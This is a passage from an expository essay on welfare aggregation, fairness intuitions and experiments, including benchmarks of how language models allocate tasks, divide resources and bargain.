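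Prioritarians can also reject Bernoulli's hypothesis. Adler and Holtug (2025), in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, point out that Harsanyi's other premises then lead to priority for the worse off, if the right attitude to risk is cautious. If the correct measure of a gamble's value to a person is the expected square root of its outcome, the toss is worth ½√10 ≈ 1.58 to each person and a certain 4 is worth 2. The toss is then worse for both of them, so the conflict disappears. But Ana and Ben prefer the toss, so the prioritarian has to say that they are wrong about what is good for them.

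### Building fairness into the scale

Fleurbaey and Zuber keep Harsanyi's sum of expected utilities but account for the badly off in how they scale each person's utility. They give everyone the same utility and the same marginal utility at the poverty line, so more risk-averse people count as worse off at any other income.

Suppose the line is £10,000 and that each person's marginal utility is

(income ÷ £10,000)^(−r)

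where r measures how averse to risk they are. If r is 0.5 for Ana and 2 for Ben, a planner who maximises the sum divides money between them as follows.

| Money to divide | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £2,760 | £7,240 |
| £20,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| £40,000 | £27,160 | £12,840 |

Neither person rises above the poverty line until both have reached it. The more risk-averse person gets more below the line and less above it. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this reasonable because a risk-averse person suffers more from poverty and benefits less from plenty.

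The method guarantees a minimum when there is enough money, and it respects unanimous preferences between gambles. It doesn't prevent large inequalities above the minimum, and when there is too little money to guarantee the minimum, Ana gets little more than a third as much as Ben.

### Do gains and losses even out?

A more practical defence of the sum is that people who lose from one decision will gain from another. John Hicks argued in 1941 that if a society kept choosing efficient changes, almost everyone would very probably end up better off.

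This can be true. Suppose Ana and Ben share a new unit every week, and a coin toss decides who has the utility function 2√x that week and who has √x. Over time, each averages a utility of 1.118 a week under the sum and 1.061 under equal shares. Harsanyi's observer expected the same figures, but Ana and Ben each live through both positions. Both gain from maximising the sum, and Rawls's objection loses its force because the person who loses this week is compensated later.

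This becomes reliable only over many weeks. Ben does better under the sum than under equal shares only if he has the steeper function in at least 41% of the weeks. His chance of falling short of that is 38% over ten weeks and about 3% over a hundred. The argument also assumes that the stakes are similar each time, and no later decision can compensate someone who dies for lack of a drug.

Repetition makes things worse for a person who has the flatter utility function every week. If Ben's utility is always √x, maximising the sum gives him 0.447 units a week instead of the 0.707 he would get from equal shares, a loss of 13.5 units over a year. Sen's disabled person is in this position, and so is somebody too poor to outbid others for a heater, a quieter street or a flood defence. Taxes and benefits could make up for their losses, but then redistribution would be protecting them, not the number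 of decisions.

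## What people and AI systems choose when total and fairness conflict

Much of the case against maximising the sum relies on intuitions about examples such as Sen's pleasure-wizard and Nozick's utility monster. Experiments can test how widely people share these intuitions. The results can't prove what is fair, because most people could be mistaken, but an argument that assumes an intuition is common is weaker if hardly anyone has it.

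### The best compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans to advise an imaginary health department. Each question described three groups of equal size and three proposals, which would shorten the wait for an appointment, shorten the journey, cut the cost of a visit or lengthen people's lives. Participants had to pick the "best compromise". One question offered these savings on the average medical visit:

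| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Maximising the sum selects proposal 2. Maximising Nash welfare selects proposal 3, which gives up a quarter of the total.

The main survey had 18 cases in which the two rules disagreed. Three people answered each case for each of the four kinds of benefit, for a total of 216 responses. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the most area, a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the largest product filled the most volume, or both.

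| What participants saw | Chose the Nash proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) |
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) |
| Both charts | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) |

In every condition, participants chose the proposal that maximised Nash welfare far more often than the one that maximised the sum. Its majority was largest with the area chart, which should have made the sum-maximising proposal more appealing. But without a chart, 29% of responses were for a proposal that maximised neither, so some participants probably found the task confusing.

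The main survey's 18 cases also cover less ground than their number might suggest, because every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. With those numbers, the sum and the product can rank two proposals in opposite orders only if one gives 101, 101 and 1 and the other gives 51 to everyone. Maximin would also choose 51 each, as would alpha-fairness with any α above about 0.47. People may simply have noticed that three equal numbers look like a compromise. In separate cases where the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42% of responses given without a chart picked it, which is hard to explain if people were comparing products.

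Moore and colleagues found the same trend with random outcomes between 1 and 101, and participants preferred the Nash proposal when it differed from maximin's. However, the sum minus a moderate penalty for inequality gave the same choices as Nash welfare throughout the main survey. The experiment is good evidence that people want to give fairness some weight, but much weaker evidence that they favour a particular formula.

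The wording "best compromise" may also have influenced the result. In a compromise, each side usually gets something, so a participant could think the health department should choose proposal 2 and still not call it a compromise. We would learn more about total welfare by asking another group which proposal the department should adopt.

Another problem is that an outcome of 1 strongly affects the product. Reducing a group's benefit from 51 to 1 divides the product by 51, while raising it from 51 to 101 only about doubles it. This effect depends on measuring benefits from zero. Suppose the benefit is years of life, and everyone would live another 30 years without any of the proposals. If the planner counts those years, the choice is between 131, 131 and 31 years and 81 years each, and Nash welfare narrowly favours the first, as the sum does. Someone who still preferred 81 years each would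 reject both rules.

The participants were American online workers who had passed a test of reading charts, which four in five applicants failed. Moore and colleagues also looked for conflicts between the two rules in three existing collections of moral judgements. By their counts, the rules disagreed in between 0.7% and 1.5% of cases. (The paper prints 15% for the largest collection, but 1,521 cases out of 98,694 is 1.5%.)

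### The total, the minimum and who earned what

Earlier experiments mostly compared maximising the total with maximin, which maximises the smallest share, and maximin was unpopular. Moore and colleagues cite studies by Bruner and by Frohlich and others in which participants preferred maximising the total. In experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups who didn't yet know their own incomes mostly agreed to maximise the average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reported in 2004 that the total and the lowest payoff both influenced how people divided money, and that these two concerns explained more of people's choices than a dislike of inequality itself did.

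These findings are compatible with a preference for Nash welfare over the sum. Someone who cares about the total but won't leave anybody with almost nothing would reject an allocation of 101, 101 and 1. They would also reject maximin when helping one person slightly means taking a lot from everyone else. Nash welfare often leads to both judgements, but so does maximising the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

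None of these rules considers how people came to have unequal amounts, although this matters a great deal to many people. In an experiment described by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, online workers did a task in pairs. One was due to receive $6 and the other nothing, but a person with no stake in the result could redistribute the money. There were three versions:

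- A lottery decided who was due the $6.
- The more productive worker was due the $6.
- A lottery decided, and half of any money taken from the first worker disappeared on the way to the second.

In the third version, equal payments would be $2 each, so a third of the money would be lost.

Americans accepted considerably more inequality when it reflected performance than when it resulted from a lottery. The Gini coefficient of the payments they chose was about 0.20 higher, compared with about 0.15 higher among Norwegians. Making redistribution costly had no significant effect in the United States and only a weakly significant one in Norway.

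The same researchers later ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, published in September 2026 as *Fairness Across the World*. Worldwide, the cost of redistribution mattered substantially less to participants than whether the inequality came from luck or performance. Countries differed mainly over whether inequality from luck is fair. Most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, while the view that only performance justifies inequality was most common in the West.

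People who redistributed money at a cost reduced the total number of dollars, but not necessarily total welfare. If each worker's utility is the square root of their money, taking $2 from the first worker leaves payments of $4 and $1 and produces the largest total utility, 3. Paying each worker $2 produces 2.83, and letting the first worker keep all $6 produces 2.45.

Many participants accepted a division when one worker had earned more through better performance, but not when a lottery had produced the same payments. This is a problem for rules that maximise the sum, Nash welfare or the lowest utility, because they depend only on final utilities and so treat the two cases the same.

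### AI systems as allocators

Researchers have given similar choices to language models, partly because organisations may use them to share out work or money. When Moore and colleagues gave their survey to GPT-4 without a description of either chart, it picked the Nash proposal in 63 of 72 responses and never picked the proposal with the largest sum. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 of 40 responses. It could usually identify the proposal with the largest sum or product when asked directly, so it doesn't seem to have been using either rule to find compromises. Like the human participants, it may have been choosing equal numbers.

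Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models on a longer exercise. The model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns a series of 50 tasks to 12 residents, who are smaller language models of unequal ability. A resident earns a commission for each task they receive, whether or not they solve it. The prompt asks the mayor to allocate work both fairly and efficiently, and reports the current level of each after every assignment. The score is:

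(1 − Gini coefficient of tasks received) × (tasks solved ÷ computing cost)

The first factor measures fairness and the second efficiency. The researchers also tested random assignment and several fixed rules.

| Who or what assigns the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: a resident with one of the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
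| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.64 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: anyone in the top six by returns so far | 0.53 | 34.3 | 17.0 |

The two top-ranked rules outscored every model, and random assignment outscored 15 of the 20 models. All the models shared the work less evenly than random assignment did, but none reached even 60% of the efficiency of the rule that aimed for high returns. GPT-5 was the most unequal and reached only 36%. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation because they gave much more work to some residents than to others, but this overstates how efficient the models were.

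Some of the inequality was probably a mistake rather than a deliberate sacrifice of fairness for a higher total. The prompt began with ratings of each resident's general ability, and the low-scoring models tended to follow these ratings more closely than the best-scoring models. A model that relied on the ratings could keep giving work to a highly rated resident whose results were mediocre.

The benchmark's measures also differ from those in the conflict between Ana and Ben. Fairness depends on how many tasks residents receive, not the utility they get from them, so equal numbers would count as perfectly fair even if each task did Ana twice as much good as Ben. Efficiency measures the town's output rather than the residents' welfare. If every assignment pays the same commission, moving one from a strong resident to a weak one leaves the residents' combined income unchanged, so a planner maximising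 their total welfare would have no reason to favour the strongest.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. When Shi and colleagues limited the models' reasoning to a single sentence, inequality rose in eight of the nine models for which they give detailed results. They interpret this as a shift towards utilitarianism, but efficiency rose in five of those models and fell in four. Adding threats of penalties for inequality to the prompt raised fairness by an average of 0.08, and by 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4, but lowered average efficiency by about 6 points. If a few extra sentences can change a model's allocations this much, it is misleading to describe the model as having a fixed welfare function.

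The models in this benchmark date from 2025. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tests how 14 models, some of them newer, allocate funds. Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human judgements about who deserves help, while smaller models tended to differ more from those judgements. All 14 showed very little demographic bias. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. The models differed mainly in whether they concentrated the money or spread it widely, and their country of origin didn't reliably predict their choices. We can't infer from either result how much total welfare the models would give up for fairness.

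Models can also judge a division as one of the recipients. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) described four pirates dividing ten items of treasure and asked models either whether their own share was acceptable or whether they wanted to swap. The models answered the same questions, in the same order, as 150 people had. The most recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched the human answers 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a small, older model.

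The models applied stricter standards of fairness than people did. They were also much more willing than people to accept Pareto-improving swaps, but they almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate and left them worse off, as people sometimes did. Ana would have to accept that kind of loss to move from the division with the largest total to equal shares.

### Agents that disagree about what is fair

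Two agents with different but reasonable standards of fairness can fail to reach an agreement and end up with nothing. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in agents that learn by trial and error, in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. It might arise, for instance, if two companies each train a negotiating system without consulting the other and choose different welfare functions.

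In their simplest game, two players choose between the payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), and both get nothing unless they choose the same option. If one agent maximises the sum and the other maximises the lower payoff, they keep choosing different options and get nothing in every round, although both would prefer to agree on either option.

Stastny and colleagues compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, separate training did little harm. In games with several efficient outcomes, separately trained agents did slightly worse when they shared a welfare function and much worse when they didn't.

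In a more complex game, two players collect coins on a grid. They get the largest total by always picking up certain coins together, but one player benefits more from these coins. The other player can make the result more equal by sometimes taking a coin alone. An agent that maximises the sum may wrongly treat this as cheating and retaliate.

The table shows how well separately trained agents did in this game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the result was the best possible under at least one of the two objectives. The fairness-adjusted objective is the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

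| First agent's objective | Second agent uses the sum | Second agent uses the fairness-adjusted sum | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Fairness-adjusted sum | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents had different objectives, they scored 0.12 with the objectives assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped, probably because the players have unequal positions in the game. The agents clash if each one's objective favours its own position, but they have little to fight over if each one's objective favours the other. *Sharing the Road* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in negotiations over road space between language models representing automated and human-driven vehicles. The effect of giving only one side a fairness objective depended on which side had it.

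Stastny and colleagues' remedy is an agent that accepts more than one objective. If its partner seems to be following another objective on the agent's own list rather than cheating, the agent picks again at random from that list instead of retaliating. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first flexible raised it to 0.91. The approach works only if the two agents' lists overlap.

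Flexible agents are also easy to exploit. Suppose Ana would accept either (4, 1) or (2, 2), but Ben insists on (2, 2). They settle on his option, so Ana gets 2 instead of 4. Both therefore have a reason to be stubborn, but if they insist on different options, they get nothing.

A better strategy can't remove this problem completely. Suppose Ana follows a strategy designed for (4, 1) and Ben follows one designed for (2, 2). Each strategy belongs to an equilibrium, so neither player can gain by abandoning their part while the other keeps to theirs. Ana can't get more than 2 against Ben's strategy, or she would have gained by abandoning her part in the (2, 2) equilibrium. For the same reason, Ben can't get more than 1 against hers. Stastny and colleagues conclude that an agent designed to do better than this against partners with other standards must leave itself open to exploitation.

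Later researchers studied such conflicts in richer settings. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy and proves that a small version has several efficient equilibria, with different players preferring different ones. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language models generally agreed more often when fairness was among their objectives than when both sides were aggressive. Conflict escalated in every negotiation that failed, but in only 2.7% of those that succeeded. However, this compares fairness only with aggression, and two agents with different ideas of fairness might still clash.

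Language models that negotiate may also agree too readily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the models accepted most offers, whereas people made strategic concessions based on norms of fairness. The total surplus could be similar despite these very different behaviours.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) examines the agreements that language models reached as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. Only 21.2% of Claude's results were close to the Pareto frontier, and 8.5% were both close to it and reasonably even. On the frontier, a reasonably even result gives neither side more than about 72% of the surplus. GPT-5.4 came close to the frontier less often, at 14.5%, but nearly as many of its results, 8.1%, met both conditions.
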